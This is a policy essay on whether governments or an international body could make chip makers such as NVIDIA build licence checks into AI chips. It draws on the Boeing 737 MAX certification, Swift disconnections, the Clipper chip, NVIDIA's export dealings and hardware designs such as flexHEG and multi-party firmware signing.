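The FAA let Boeing resume issuing certificates in stages. From 29 September 2025, Boeing and the agency issued them on alternating weeks for some MAX and 787 aircraft (FAA, 2025). Over eight months, the FAA found similar production quality whether it or Boeing had issued the certificate. Since 20 July 2026, Boeing has again been able to issue them for all its MAX and 787 planes. The FAA renewed the company's wider ODA authority in May 2025 for three years.

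The alternating weeks were a sensible test, and the FAA could run it only because it had kept enough inspectors. The test was limited, because Boeing knew that the agency was watching and because inspecting a finished plane might not reveal a design flaw. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) also found that the agency's methods for finding and resolving production problems were not effective. The Inspector General still lists two of its 14 recommendations from 2021 as open. One is to update the rule on adding new technology to an existing model, as Boeing did when it added MCAS to the 737.

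An authorizing body would start from a weaker position than the FAA because AI chips will run without official approval until someone builds in a check. The FAA can keep new planes out of service by refusing to sign the certificates that airlines legally need to fly them. Failures would also be harder to notice, because a training run that got around a licence might leave nothing for investigators to find, whereas a plane crash starts an investigation within hours.

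### Three disconnections from Swift

Swift carries the messages that banks use to tell each other to make payments, but it holds no money. It is a cooperative under Belgian law, owned by financial institutions, and connects more than 11,000 banks and other organisations in over 200 countries. A bank without access has great difficulty making international payments because the alternatives are much smaller. Russia's own messaging system, for example, had around 400 users in 2022 (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2022).

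Swift did not always do as governments asked. According to *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019), an international body that fights money laundering sought access to Swift's records in 1992. Swift refused for most of the 1990s, arguing that it was like a telephone company and that officials should ask the banks. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed the records. Swift gave way and had little choice, because it kept a copy of all its data in Virginia.

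Cutting off a bank is a more drastic step, and Swift has taken it under several different kinds of pressure.

Nineteen Iranian banks were using Swift in 2010. On 2 February 2012, a US Senate committee approved wording that would have let the government impose sanctions on Swift if it kept serving them. In March, the EU banned messaging companies from serving the Iranian banks on its sanctions list, partly because of this pressure and partly because of its own concern about Iran's nuclear programme. On 15 March, Swift (2012) announced that the EU decision "forces Swift to take action" and said it would disconnect the banks two days later.

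The US threat became law that August. The US Code's *Reports on, and authorization of imposition of sanctions* (2021) let the president punish messaging companies that knowingly served listed Iranian banks. A company was exempt if its home country required it to cut off a similar group of banks and it had done so. Swift was therefore safe from these penalties as long as European law required a similar cutoff and Swift complied.

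That protection depended on the two governments agreeing. After the nuclear deal with Iran, the EU took many Iranian banks off its sanctions list in January 2016, and Swift reconnected them. In 2018 President Trump left the deal and prepared to restore American sanctions. European governments tried to persuade Washington to exempt Swift (Manson, 2018, *Europe steps up drive to exempt Swift from Iran sanctions*), but the US Treasury secretary told Swift to disconnect the listed banks "as soon as technologically feasible" (bne IntelliNews, *SWIFT suspends Iranian banks' use of interbank transfer network*).

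The EU's blocking statute forbade European companies to comply with these sanctions, so Swift risked a penalty whether or not it complied. On 5 November, the day the sanctions returned, it suspended some Iranian banks' access. Its statement did not mention American sanctions, according to Reuters' *SWIFT Says Suspending Some Iranian Banks' Access*. Swift still says it made the decision for the stability of the financial system. Farrell and Newman treat it as a response to the American threat, which is much more likely given the timing.

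**Russia, 2022.** After Russia invaded Ukraine, the law and the threats again required the same thing of Swift. The United States and Britain pushed for a ban, according to Rappler (2022), and on 2 March the EU ordered Swift to cut off seven Russian banks from 12 March. According to the European Commission's *Ukraine* (2022), the ten-day delay gave Swift and others time to make the change with less harm to European businesses. The EU left out Sberbank and Gazprombank because they handled most payments for its oil and gas imports, DW reported. There is no sign that Swift asked for this important exemption.

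In all three years, governments decided which banks would lose access. Swift was as hard to replace as any chip maker, but this made it more useful to governments without giving it much power over them. Farrell and Newman argue that cutting off banks in 2012 took joint pressure from the United States and the EU, the two places where Swift was most exposed. They think the EU would probably not have acted alone, and that the United States might have struggled against determined European opposition. The events of 2018 suggest that the United States needed less help than that, at least when the EU did not back its opposition with an equally frightening penalty.

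Disconnecting a bank is also a simple job. Swift already controlled who could use its network, so it had nothing to invent and could not plausibly call the order impossible. Anyone could see from the banks' connections whether it had obeyed. Refusing to renew licences for AI chips might be as simple once the chips could check them, but designing such chips would be a very different request. Swift's member banks also need access to American finance, which made the US threat credible.

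### The Clipper chip

The National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency that makes and breaks codes, designed the Clipper chip and introduced it in 1993. The chip encrypted phone calls and data but left officials a way to decode them. Because the NSA designed it, the government did not need a company's engineers to invent the control.

Each chip had its own key, and the government planned to split a copy between two agencies. With every call, the chip sent a block of data called the Law Enforcement Access Field, which contained the chip's identity and a scrambled copy of that call's key. Officials with legal permission could combine the two halves of the chip's key, use it to unscramble the call's key, and listen.

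In 1994, Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a serious flaw in the Clipper chip that let users keep the government out of their calls. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, a policy group, mistakenly describes the flaw as allowing unauthorized access through the government's backdoor. A chip would not decode a call unless the access field looked valid, but it tested the field with a checksum of only 16 bits, which has 65,536 possible values. A computer could try random fields until one passed, which took under an hour on average. The call would then be encrypted with the NSA's method, and the field would be useless to officials.

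The flaw was embarrassing, but a better checksum could have made such forgeries much harder. Weak demand was a bigger problem. The government did not require private companies to use Clipper, and people who wanted encryption could get it elsewhere without a government key. Only one commercial phone ever included the chip, according to the Center, and support in the Clinton administration and Congress disappeared. The project was effectively over by 1996.

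Manufacturers and buyers won this dispute by not adopting the product, without negotiating over the rules, their timing or any exemptions. No single company had to be irreplaceable. Even if the NSA replaced a private designer, it still needed customers.

The Center opposes the Chip Security Act and offers Clipper as a warning against it. The comparison is reasonable on security, since even the NSA's specialists made a mistake that an outsider found within about a year. It is weaker on adoption. A phone buyer in 1994 gave up little by choosing a model without Clipper, but an AI developer that refused every controlled American chip would have to use slower or scarcer ones. Congress could also require a check on AI chips, whereas the government never made Clipper compulsory.

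### When did dependence give a firm leverage?

The cases differ in what the firm had to do, how easily officials could check it, and what they could do about a refusal.

| Case | New work for the firm | Could officials check the result? | Penalty for refusing | Who prevailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact tracing | A change to the phone's operating system | Yes, by testing the app | None | Apple and Google |
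| 737 MAX | Judging the safety of its own new design | Easily for finished planes, poorly for MCAS | Fines, grounding, loss of delegated work | Boeing on the 2022 deadline; the FAA on final certificates for several years |
| Swift | Almost none | Yes, at once | EU penalties, US sanctions | The EU and the US; the US alone in 2018 |
| Clipper | Fitting a finished chip into products | Yes | None | Manufacturers and buyers |

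The clearest pattern in the table is that companies got their way where they faced no penalty. Swift's case gives this some support. The company, its network and its technical task were much the same in 2012 and 2018, but by 2018 the EU no longer wanted the banks cut off, and Swift followed the side whose threat was more dangerous.

Penalties did less for the FAA, because nobody at the agency knew enough about MCAS to object to it. The FAA had power over Boeing and used it to ground the MAX after the crashes, but it had not known earlier that it needed to act. It did much better when it took over issuing the certificates for finished planes, a task its own inspectors understood. Power over a firm seems to be most useful when officials can judge the firm's work for themselves.

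Contact tracing suggests that time matters too. Britain and France wanted an app within weeks, during an epidemic, which was too little time to produce another phone operating system. But a public body has some choice even then, as their different responses to the same refusal show. Britain gave up its design to get an app that worked on more phones, while France accepted poorer performance to keep control of its own design.

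None of the cases combines the two features that would matter most for compute authorization. A chip maker would have to build something new and difficult inside a product that outsiders cannot easily inspect, as Boeing did, and it would do so for a government that could penalize refusal heavily, as the United States could with Swift. The Swift cases suggest that the chip maker would obey, but the 737 MAX gives reason to doubt that officials would know whether it had done the job well.

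These four cases were chosen because they ended differently, so they cannot show how often firms prevail. They also differ in so many other ways that several explanations fit all of them. Swift may have complied because governments threatened it, because the task was easy, or because a cooperative owned by banks has little to gain from defying financial regulators. The records are also uneven. The House committee collected about 600,000 pages on the 737 MAX, but Apple's discussions with France took place largely in private.

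Other cases could give a different impression. Carmakers, for instance, had to build new pollution controls under the threat of large fines, which is closer to what a chip maker would face. Most did, but Volkswagen programmed millions of diesel cars to recognise an official test and pollute more on the road.

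## Can governments simply compel the firms?

Governments can fine chip makers and cloud companies, block their sales and, in an emergency, direct their production. A sceptic might therefore doubt that any of these firms could bargain over a rule its own government seriously wanted. NVIDIA needs permission to export its most advanced chips to many countries, and US law allows up to twenty years in prison for wilfully breaking the export rules. A firm that expects to be fined more than it would save by disobeying will obey, however hard it is to replace.

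Governments can compel chip makers and cloud operators to a large extent. They have stopped chip sales almost overnight, and the companies complied. But most of governments' legal powers over these firms only let them forbid things, and compute authorization also requires someone to build the system.

### Powers to stop and powers to build

In April 2025, the US government told NVIDIA that it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China, an order the government could enforce without NVIDIA's engineers. NVIDIA stopped shipping the chip and took a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for stock and components it could no longer use.

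American law also reaches foreign companies. Under the foreign direct product rule, a chip made abroad can need a US licence if its manufacturer used certain American tools or software. TSMC uses both, so Washington was able to end the company's sales to Huawei in 2020. The Dutch company ASML, the only maker of machines that print the finest circuits, relies on American components.

Taiwan and the Netherlands have powers of their own. Taiwan requires permits for exports of strategic technology and in June 2025 extended this requirement to all such sales to Huawei. It can also block large investments by TSMC abroad, and a government fund owns about 6 percent of the company. The Dutch government has never let ASML ship its most advanced machines to China.

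| State | Firms it can reach | What it can order | What it can hardly order |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | NVIDIA and the hyperscalers directly; TSMC and ASML through American technology | An end to sales, fines, access to records, priority for government orders | A licence check that resists tampering, by a set date |
| Taiwan | TSMC | An end to exports, limits on moving technology abroad | A new process that works well at a foreign factory |
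| Netherlands | ASML | An end to exports of machines and of some servicing | Faster production of machines that take years to develop |

In 2025 the Dutch government used a stronger power over a chip maker, but it could not make the firm's factory in China ship chips. That September it invoked a 1952 law that let a minister block or reverse decisions at Nexperia, a Dutch firm with a Chinese owner. China responded by stopping exports from Nexperia's factory there, and European carmakers warned of shortages. The minister suspended the order in November.

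Government production orders sometimes work. The US Defense Production Act of 1950, which lapses unless Congress renews it, lets the president require companies to put government orders first. In 2020, President Trump used it to press General Motors to make ventilators, and GM and its partner Ventec delivered 30,000 within about five months. But Ventec had already designed the ventilator, and it was easy to test whether a finished one worked.

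Apple's 2016 dispute with the FBI was closer to what a chip maker would face. A court ordered Apple to help the FBI unlock an iPhone used by one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. Apple would have had to write a version of its operating system without the usual limits on guessing a passcode, then sign it so that the phone would accept it. The company estimated that the work would take six to ten people two to four weeks. Apple challenged the order, and the FBI dropped the case after someone else found a way into the phone. No appeals court decided whether the government could compel a company to write and sign software. The government had relied on a general law from 1789, but Congress could give a compute authorization body much clearer authority.

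Congress could also push NVIDIA to do the engineering by banning the sale of any AI chip without an approved licence check. NVIDIA would then lose revenue for every month it was late, and the government would not have to prove that the company's engineers had worked too slowly. This is probably the best tool a government has, but officials would need to know whether a check was good enough to approve. They would also have to be willing to cut off their country's supply of new AI chips if NVIDIA missed the deadline, and CNAS estimates that the development work could take 18 months to four years. Congress waived a safety deadline in 2022 when Boeing was about to miss it.

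### A quarter of the proceeds

The US government has already used its power over exports to extract a share of NVIDIA's revenue. After the government blocked the H20, NVIDIA and its rival AMD agreed to give it 15 percent of their revenue from such sales to China, and the government let the sales resume. It later negotiated a larger share for the H200, a more powerful chip. Huang told House investigators on 1 December 2026 that Trump had first asked for 50 percent and that he had offered 15 (Cameron, 2026, *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*). They settled on 25 percent.

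The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so in January 2026 Trump imposed a 25 percent tariff on imports of certain advanced chips. The Congressional Research Service (2026) describes this tariff as the means of collecting the fee. The tariff applies when the chips are intended for customers outside the United States, according to Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). A chip made in Taiwan for a Chinese buyer therefore incurs the tariff when it enters the United States on its way to China.

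NVIDIA's lawyers may have influenced this design. Representative Gregory Meeks, a New York Democrat, said the company's general counsel told investigators he had warned NVIDIA that paying the government directly lacked a legal basis (The Intellectualist, 2026, *Nvidia's Top Lawyer Reveals Trump Negotiated Payment for China Chip Sales*).

The revenue deal supports the sceptic in one respect, because NVIDIA agreed to pay a quarter of the proceeds rather than lose the sales. But Huang bargained, and the agreed share was closer to his figure than to the president's. Most of what the government gained was money. CNAS had proposed offering market access in return for security features in the chips, but the published terms for China include limits on quantities and checks on buyers, and no new security features.

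The arrangement may even make the government's threats less believable. At a 25 percent rate, blocking $10 billion of sales would cost the Treasury $2.5 billion. That is a small sum for the US government, but officials who want to punish NVIDIA by stopping its exports would have to argue against colleagues who want the revenue.

NVIDIA needed permission from China's government as well as Washington to sell H200s in China. In July 2026, a US Commerce Department official told Congress that very few of the chips had reached mainland China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent began in August under import licences that Beijing granted case by case. US licences were thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs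 finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

### The government and NVIDIA's board

In November 2026, reports that a Chinese intelligence operation had targeted Huang put NVIDIA under more political pressure than it had ever faced. The reports concerned his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, the Singapore company suspected of helping Chinese firms use restricted chips. China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless. Huang says he did not believe the former executive was a spy and never gave her confidential information. NVIDIA's board opened an investigation on 8 November, which is continuing. When it began, no finding had established that he knowingly helped Chinese intelligence or that anyone had obtained company secrets, according to IANS's *US senators push tougher China AI chip curbs* (2026).

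Huang resigned on 12 November, and the chief financial officer, Colette Kress, took over temporarily, as PBS News reported in *What we know after Jensen Huang's resignation as Nvidia's CEO* (2026). On 17 November, the chairman, Harvey Jones, told investors that the company did not intend to bring Huang back. Six days later, the board voted unanimously to reinstate him. NVIDIA said it had received "input from senior levels of the United States government" and was confident that his return posed no risk to national security.

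Trump had campaigned for Huang's return all week. The news site Semafor reported that he joined a board meeting by telephone to argue for it, according to Mollman in *Donald Trump's Role in Jensen Huang's Reinstatement Under Scrutiny*. The White House confirmed that he was "totally involved". Asked whether the fall in NVIDIA's share price had influenced him, Trump answered "Probably so", but said the long term mattered more, according to Gioino (2026) in *'Totally involved'*. The shares rose more than 30 percent on the day of the announcement.

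This episode suggests that a president can influence who runs NVIDIA without any legal power to choose its chief executive. It also illustrates what Lindblom called the privileged position of business, because the president used his influence to help a company whose success he considered important to the country. A government that intervenes to protect a firm's chief executive may be reluctant to impose a ruinous fine on it.

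Congress took the opposite approach. Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, responded to the allegations by calling for the Chip Security Act and two other bills on chip technology. House investigators questioned Huang for more than eleven hours. At the Senate hearing on 3 December, one Republican called for subpoenas of NVIDIA's board members, and the committee authorized one for the commerce secretary in case he refused to appear, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026). A Justice Department official said the same day that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or NVIDIA. When officials are divided, a company threatened by one branch of government can seek support from another.

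In his *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang conceded to the senators that the government "sets policy" and that NVIDIA's responsibility is to comply fully. But he added that no company alone could stop smuggling. NVIDIA sells many of its chips to computer makers, whose customers may rent them out, and Huang said under questioning that the final users were not his customers. He also warned that some customers or countries might not accept Fleet Intelligence, NVIDIA's tracking software.

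These are reasonable points about a complicated supply chain, but they are convenient for NVIDIA. A promise of full compliance is less useful to a regulator if the company has the best information about what compliance can achieve. The senators could have asked for sales records, lists of known intermediaries and the results of NVIDIA's own tests, which would have let other experts check some of his answers.

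### New oversight posts

On 17 November, NVIDIA also announced a board committee on national security and export controls. Its three directors would meet at least four times a year and take advice from outside experts. The company's existing trade compliance and national security teams would report directly to the committee and, on daily matters, to Kress.

When Huang returned on 23 November, NVIDIA said it would hire a chief compliance officer who would answer to a different board committee, the one for corporate governance. A week later, it said the officer would instead report to the chief executive and the board (Bonifacic, 2026, *NVIDIA's new chief compliance officer will report directly to Jensen Huang*). The chief security officer and a new vice president for global intelligence will also report to Huang.

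A compliance chief who answers to Huang may find it harder to object to a large sale that he wants, although this reporting line is common and the officer will still have access to the board. Boeing's experience with employees who acted for the aviation regulator suggests that formal independence inside a company can be weaker than it looks.

The changes came within weeks, without a court order or a new law, so political pressure can alter a company's organisation quickly. It is too early to tell whether the changes will affect the company's decisions. NVIDIA also said it supported legislation to give the Commerce Department's new remote-access rules a firmer legal basis, although those rules restrict NVIDIA's sales.

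### When a supplier keeps control

A separate dispute shows what the US government can do to a company that sells it a product and keeps some control over how the product works. Anthropic prohibited the use of its AI model, Claude, for lethal autonomous warfare and domestic surveillance. The Pentagon wanted these restrictions relaxed. Anthropic refused, and in March 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk and excluded Claude from its systems.

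The department relied partly on a 2018 law that lets agencies exclude an information technology supplier to protect national security. The agency's head must find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and the supplier must get a chance to respond. The law covers the risk that someone may "sabotage" or "otherwise manipulate" a product to "deny" or "disrupt" its use.

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion on 25 September by two votes to one. The majority noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude and that these had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude to be used in a military operation abroad, which left the department unsure that Claude would work when needed.

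The judges disagreed about whether the law required a hostile motive. Anthropic argued that Congress had been thinking of enemy states and saboteurs. The majority read "deny" to mean declining to allow something, and ruled that the risk depended on what Anthropic did, not why. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought the law covered only subversive acts carried out through deception. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article from a technology industry association, warns that the ruling could let the government treat ordinary contract terms as a security threat.

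The legal position is still uncertain. In August, a federal judge in California ruled that a parallel designation under another law was unlawful retaliation against Anthropic (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). The appeals court rejected Anthropic's separate free-speech argument, finding that the department had acted because the company refused a contract term. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

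A company that holds the signing key for an AI chip's firmware can decline to issue a repair, and an authorizing body can decline to renew the chip's operating licence. Under the appeals court majority's definition, either refusal might count as denying the use of a product, even if the reason were public safety. The Pentagon could then refuse to buy chips with a licence check, or insist on versions without one. The government, rather than the chip maker, would then be creating the kind of military exemption Buterin expects.

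The case also supports the view that a government will punish an American company that refuses its terms. But the punishment was exclusion, which did not give the Pentagon a version of Claude without the restrictions. The department could turn Anthropic away because it had other suppliers. In 2025 it had awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Excluding NVIDIA would harm the department far more, since many of the alternative AI systems it might buy run on NVIDIA's chips.

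### When the firms disagree

Governments can also take advantage of the companies' conflicting interests. The GAIN AI Act, which NVIDIA fought in 2025, would have made chip makers offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China and other countries under an arms embargo. That November, The Wall Street Journal reported that Microsoft publicly supported the bill and that officials from Amazon's cloud division had privately told Senate staff they did too. Both companies buy huge numbers of NVIDIA's chips and would have gained priority over Chinese buyers. NVIDIA wanted to sell to both American and Chinese customers and said its American customers were not short of chips.

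A regulator could learn a lot from such a split. Microsoft knows when its orders arrive late and Amazon designs AI chips itself, so they could challenge some of NVIDIA's claims about supply or engineering. Their support would also make it harder for NVIDIA to present a rule as an attack on the whole American technology industry. But a company that supports a rule for its own benefit will help the regulator only with the parts that benefit it. The GAIN AI Act would have given Microsoft and Amazon earlier access to chips, with no new duty to check how anyone used them.

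Congress left the bill out of the 2025 defence package despite their reported support, so rivalry does not guarantee that the regulator's side wins. NVIDIA has since moved closer to the bill's aim. In November 2026, it said it had always supported "first and best" access for customers in the United States and allied countries, and that it trusted Congress to limit which chips could go to countries of concern and how many. The statement followed weeks of scandal, so political pressure is a more likely explanation for the shift than competition from NVIDIA's customers.

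Rivalry between firms should help governments most when a rule costs one firm much more than another, or when one firm can prove that a function its competitor calls impossible works. If Google put a licence check into its TPUs, NVIDIA could hardly claim that no AI chip could have one. Google might add the check willingly if the rule made NVIDIA's chips less attractive to customers.

The firms have more reason to unite when a rule threatens all of them. An operating licence could reduce NVIDIA's foreign sales and interrupt the services that Microsoft, Amazon and Google sell. All four might then ask for a late start and a high threshold, even without coordinating. A firm that hoped to gain from the rule might still stay quiet if it depended on NVIDIA for its next chips. A regulator could make it easier for such a firm to speak by taking technical evidence in confidence, but outsiders would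 then find it harder to check that evidence.

### A regulator without a state

An international authorizing body would have these powers only if governments lent them to it. On its own, it could not fine NVIDIA, stop a shipment from Taiwan or send police into a data centre in Virginia. If NVIDIA ignored its instructions, the body would have to ask the US government to act.

Legal compulsion would reduce NVIDIA's leverage only if the US government agreed to use it, and the government might make similar demands in return. In the earlier bargaining example, a strict rule was worth 40 more to the public than the lenient one the chip maker offered. Before forcing the chip maker to accept the strict rule, the government could ask the international body for concessions worth almost 40. These might include exemptions for the US armed forces, control over who inspects American data centres, or extra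 computing power for American companies.

Washington might ask for less than it could get. Americans would share the benefits if the rule prevented an AI catastrophe, and voters could punish politicians who obstructed it. A treaty could also settle the concessions in advance, when the government might be less certain of its bargaining position. But the US government has already used access to chips to raise money, reward allies and strengthen its own industry, so it would probably use its control over NVIDIA to its own advantage too.

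The firms might also keep some leverage. Washington could order NVIDIA to comply with the international body's rule but might still have to rely on the company to explain what was technically possible. If NVIDIA persuaded American officials that a strict check would not work, the body would hear the same claim from both the government and the company, and it might have no engineers with the access to NVIDIA's designs needed to verify it.

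If the body also needed export controls from Taiwan and the Netherlands, each could threaten to withhold its cooperation. Washington would be in the strongest position because it can regulate TSMC and ASML through the American technology they use, and because Taiwan depends on it for arms. If Washington opposed the body's rule, Taiwanese and Dutch support would do little to change NVIDIA's firmware. An American threat outweighed European opposition in the Swift case in 2018. China would have similar control over Huawei's chips, and American law cannot make anyone redesign them.

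Taiwan has an additional problem, because it is not a member of the United Nations and most governments do not recognise it as a state. Beijing would probably object if Taiwan signed a treaty on AI chips under its own name, even though TSMC makes most of the chips such a treaty would cover. Taiwan is not a member of the International Atomic Energy Agency, a UN-linked body, either, but the agency has inspected its nuclear sites for half a century under an agreement that includes the United States. If an authorizing body copied this arrangement for chip factories, it would gain access to TSMC, but that access would also depend on Washington.

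## Which designs would make the firms easier to replace?

An authorizing body that cannot force NVIDIA to implement a rule might arrange for someone else to do it. Engineers have proposed a separate processor to enforce the rules, designs published for any company to build, and firmware that several parties must sign. Governments could also set deadlines, bring in rival suppliers and appoint inspectors. These options differ in how much they would reduce a firm's control over what a rule measures, when it starts and whom it exempts.

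### A separate processor in a sealed enclosure

The most ambitious proposal is flexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes two additions to an AI chip. The first is a small "guarantee processor" that sits between the chip and the outside world and can read all data going in or out. The second is a sealed enclosure around the processor, the chip and the chip's memory. If someone tries to open the enclosure, sensors trigger the deletion of the secret keys and can also blow fuses that permanently disable the AI chip.

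The chip's owner, a government, or a quorum of states (a minimum number that must agree) could set the rules that the guarantee processor enforces. If the owner sets them, the processor mainly helps the owner prove things to others, such as that training a model took less than a certain amount of computing. New rules would arrive as firmware updates, and the chip would stop working if its owner went too long, perhaps three months, without installing one.

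Giving the guarantee processor its own public firmware would take much of the rule-making away from the chip designer. If the authorizing body wanted to count operations differently, its own programmers could change that firmware without changing the GPU's. They would still need accurate information about what the GPU was doing. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest reading some of it from the GPU's memory. NVIDIA allows other companies' devices to do this, but the version of its confidential computing mode available in early 2025 blocked them. NVIDIA could therefore still make a rule harder to enforce by changing what outsiders can read.

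The guarantee processor could also repeat a random sample of the GPU's calculations and compare the results. It would need about half a percent of a Blackwell GPU's computing power to keep up with one of that GPU's 192 main computing units.

The designer's control over timing depends on where the guarantee processor is placed. Petrie and Aarne estimate that building it into all the leading AI chips would take one to four years, and that older chips would remain useful for the most advanced AI work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If chip makers began in January 2027, the change would be complete between late 2030 and the end of 2034.

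A faster option is to put the authorization mechanism in the network card that connects a GPU to the rest of the cluster. The card already handles the data that passes between machines, and the GPU's designer does not have to make it. Amazon, for instance, uses its own network cards in racks of NVIDIA GPUs. Petrie and Aarne think deployment could take two to four years if the new card proved easy to fit. They propose that an outside team do the research for $10 million to $100 million. Their estimates for the separate tasks add up to roughly 40 to 90 person-years, not counting the work of combining them.

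Installing the cards in working data centres would still require substantial help from the operators or chip designers. The authorizing body would then depend less on NVIDIA and more on companies such as Amazon. An added card is also easier to disconnect than a circuit inside the chip, so it would need a good enclosure.

Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027, but in April 2026 Ansari still listed it among mechanisms that need research and development. Nobody had published an estimate of how much a chip would slow down if all its data passed through another processor. Petrie and colleagues expect early versions to support only simpler rules and to need occasional visits from inspectors.

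### Published designs for the root of trust

A guarantee processor needs its own root of trust, and engineers have already published designs for one. *Mjolnir* (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, 2026) reports that an open design called OpenTitan ships in Chromebook laptops, and that another, Caliptra, is in production for data-centre chips. *Tock* (2026) describes an open-source operating system, also called Tock, that is used commercially on security chips in laptops and servers. One company used Tock for a few months and then designed its own operating system for its servers' root of trust, which suggests that a capable firm can replace this kind of software when it has published code to learn from.

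In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) see two problems with adapting a commercial security module instead of an open one. Chip makers often tie these modules closely to their other secret technology, so a government could not easily order a second company to copy one. They also hurry to release new chips before their competitors, which leaves less time for security testing. Open projects usually have little money, but governments or philanthropists could fund them at little cost.

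Published firmware would also let a public attestation service stop relying on NVIDIA for the fingerprints of genuine firmware. The authorizing body's staff could compile the code and calculate the fingerprint themselves, provided that compiling it always produces exactly the same file. If NVIDIA then changed the firmware to favour one customer, the fingerprint would change too. The body would still need reliable records of the chips' keys.

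Publishing a security design does not change whose signature the chip accepts. If NVIDIA built the open-source Caliptra design into a GPU and gave it only NVIDIA's public key, anyone could read the firmware and suggest a fix, but the chip would load only firmware that NVIDIA had signed. The rest of the GPU could also remain secret.

Open chip designs would do little to make TSMC easier to replace, because an open design still needs a factory. Engineers plan a chip's layout with a process design kit, a set of files that describe what a particular factory can make. Some factories have published their kits, but *Toward Open-Source Chiplets for HPC and AI* (2025) identifies the lack of open kits for advanced processes as a main obstacle to fully open chips. Only the advanced foundries can release those kits, so designers cannot solve the problem themselves.

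Open designs can also have security flaws. MacDonald and colleagues used AI agents to search three open root-of-trust projects, and the maintainers confirmed 64 previously unknown security bugs. Outsiders can help find such bugs when the code is public, but attackers can look for them too.

### Three signatures out of five

NVIDIA's signature alone is enough to change the firmware of its GPUs. Petrie and Aarne would have the guarantee processor require signatures from several parties. Suppose the parties are the chip maker, the authorizing body, two governments and an independent laboratory, and any three of the five must sign. The processor would check an update like this:

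1. It calculates a fingerprint of the update.
2. It checks each signature against its list of five public keys and ignores signatures from anyone else.
3. It counts each party only once, even if that party signed several times.
4. It installs the update if the count reaches three.

If an update needs signatures from three of five parties, four of the ten possible groups of signers leave out the maker. The maker could not remove a licence check by itself or block an update that three of the others supported. An update would fail only if three parties refused to sign it, and a thief would need three signing keys to forge one.

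The number of signatures required could depend on the change. Replacing all the firmware might take four, while changing the value of an existing setting might take three. If the firmware already counted operations, the body could lower a limit from 10^26 to 10^25 by getting signatures on a small settings file. Nobody would have to write new code, so the maker could not delay the change by saying its engineers were busy.

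Split signing cannot make anyone write an update. If researchers found a serious flaw in the GPU's firmware and the maker declined to repair it, the other four parties would have nothing to sign. They could hire programmers, but the programmers would need the source code and time to understand the chip. That would be manageable for the guarantee processor, whose code is published, but it might be close to impossible for NVIDIA's own firmware without NVIDIA's help.

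The signature check also has to be in a part of the chip that the maker cannot later replace, or the maker could load firmware that skips the check. The five public keys would have to go into the chip during manufacture, so most chips already in service could not reliably use split signing.

Someone would have to choose the five parties. Aarne and Petrie expect that some large multinational companies might have enough leverage to negotiate a vote. One vote in five would do little harm, but if the maker persuaded the others that, for safety, its signature should always be among the three, it would have a formal veto.

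If every update expired after a few months, disagreement over the next one could be dangerous because it would lock all the chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest that new rules should need the approval of every major state or bloc in the agreement, while a smaller group, such as a majority, could extend the old rules. They warn against letting a single party grant an extension, because it could publicly agree to a stricter rule and secretly keep some of its own data centres on the old one.

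### One signature for all devices

Under split signing, three of the five parties could still agree to exempt a favoured company. Buterin's soft pause, from *d/acc* (2025), would prevent this because its weekly signatures work on every device or none, so a cloud company could not trade its cooperation for permission to keep its own AI laboratory running.

Somebody would still have to define the "industrial-scale" hardware that must carry the trusted chip. Aarne and Petrie note that NVIDIA's best gaming GPUs are not dramatically less powerful for AI than its data-centre GPUs, but they would still probably exempt consumer chips, with some effort to keep people from assembling them into large clusters. US export controls show that a workable definition is possible, although companies found legal ways around the first version and smugglers now evade the revised one.

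Even a small exemption would weaken a pause. Suppose the world's AI computing power doubles every ten months, the rate one estimate gives for NVIDIA's chips, and nobody retires old hardware. If every new chip carried the module, a pause could stop 90 percent of computing power, Buterin's minimum, after about 33 months. If 5 percent of new computing power were exempt, it would take about 42 months. A pause could then never stop 99 percent, which would take five and a half years without the exemption.

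The definition of industrial-scale hardware could also go out of date. In the same essay, Buterin criticises SB 1047, a California bill that covered AI models costing more than $100 million to train, because the makers of DeepSeek V3 had since trained a leading model for about $6 million. Each revision of the definition would give chip makers another chance to argue for an exemption.

Requiring all three signatures makes it easy to stop the hardware, including by accident. If each body failed to sign on time once in a thousand weeks, and the failures were unrelated, the world's AI hardware would stop needlessly about once every six years. If any two signatures were enough, this would happen about once in 6,000 years. But then a body that saw a danger could not stop the hardware without persuading another.

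All-or-nothing signatures could also unite the companies. A company that cannot get an exemption has a stronger reason to argue that the bodies should never use the pause. Since a pause would stop useful services along with dangerous projects, officials might agree.

### Deadlines with a default

Boeing's 2022 waiver suggests that firms may not believe a threat to ban their products if they miss a deadline. A milder rule that applies automatically when a firm is late might be more believable. For example, a law could let a maker that missed the deadline sell its chips only to data centres that accept resident inspectors and government power meters.

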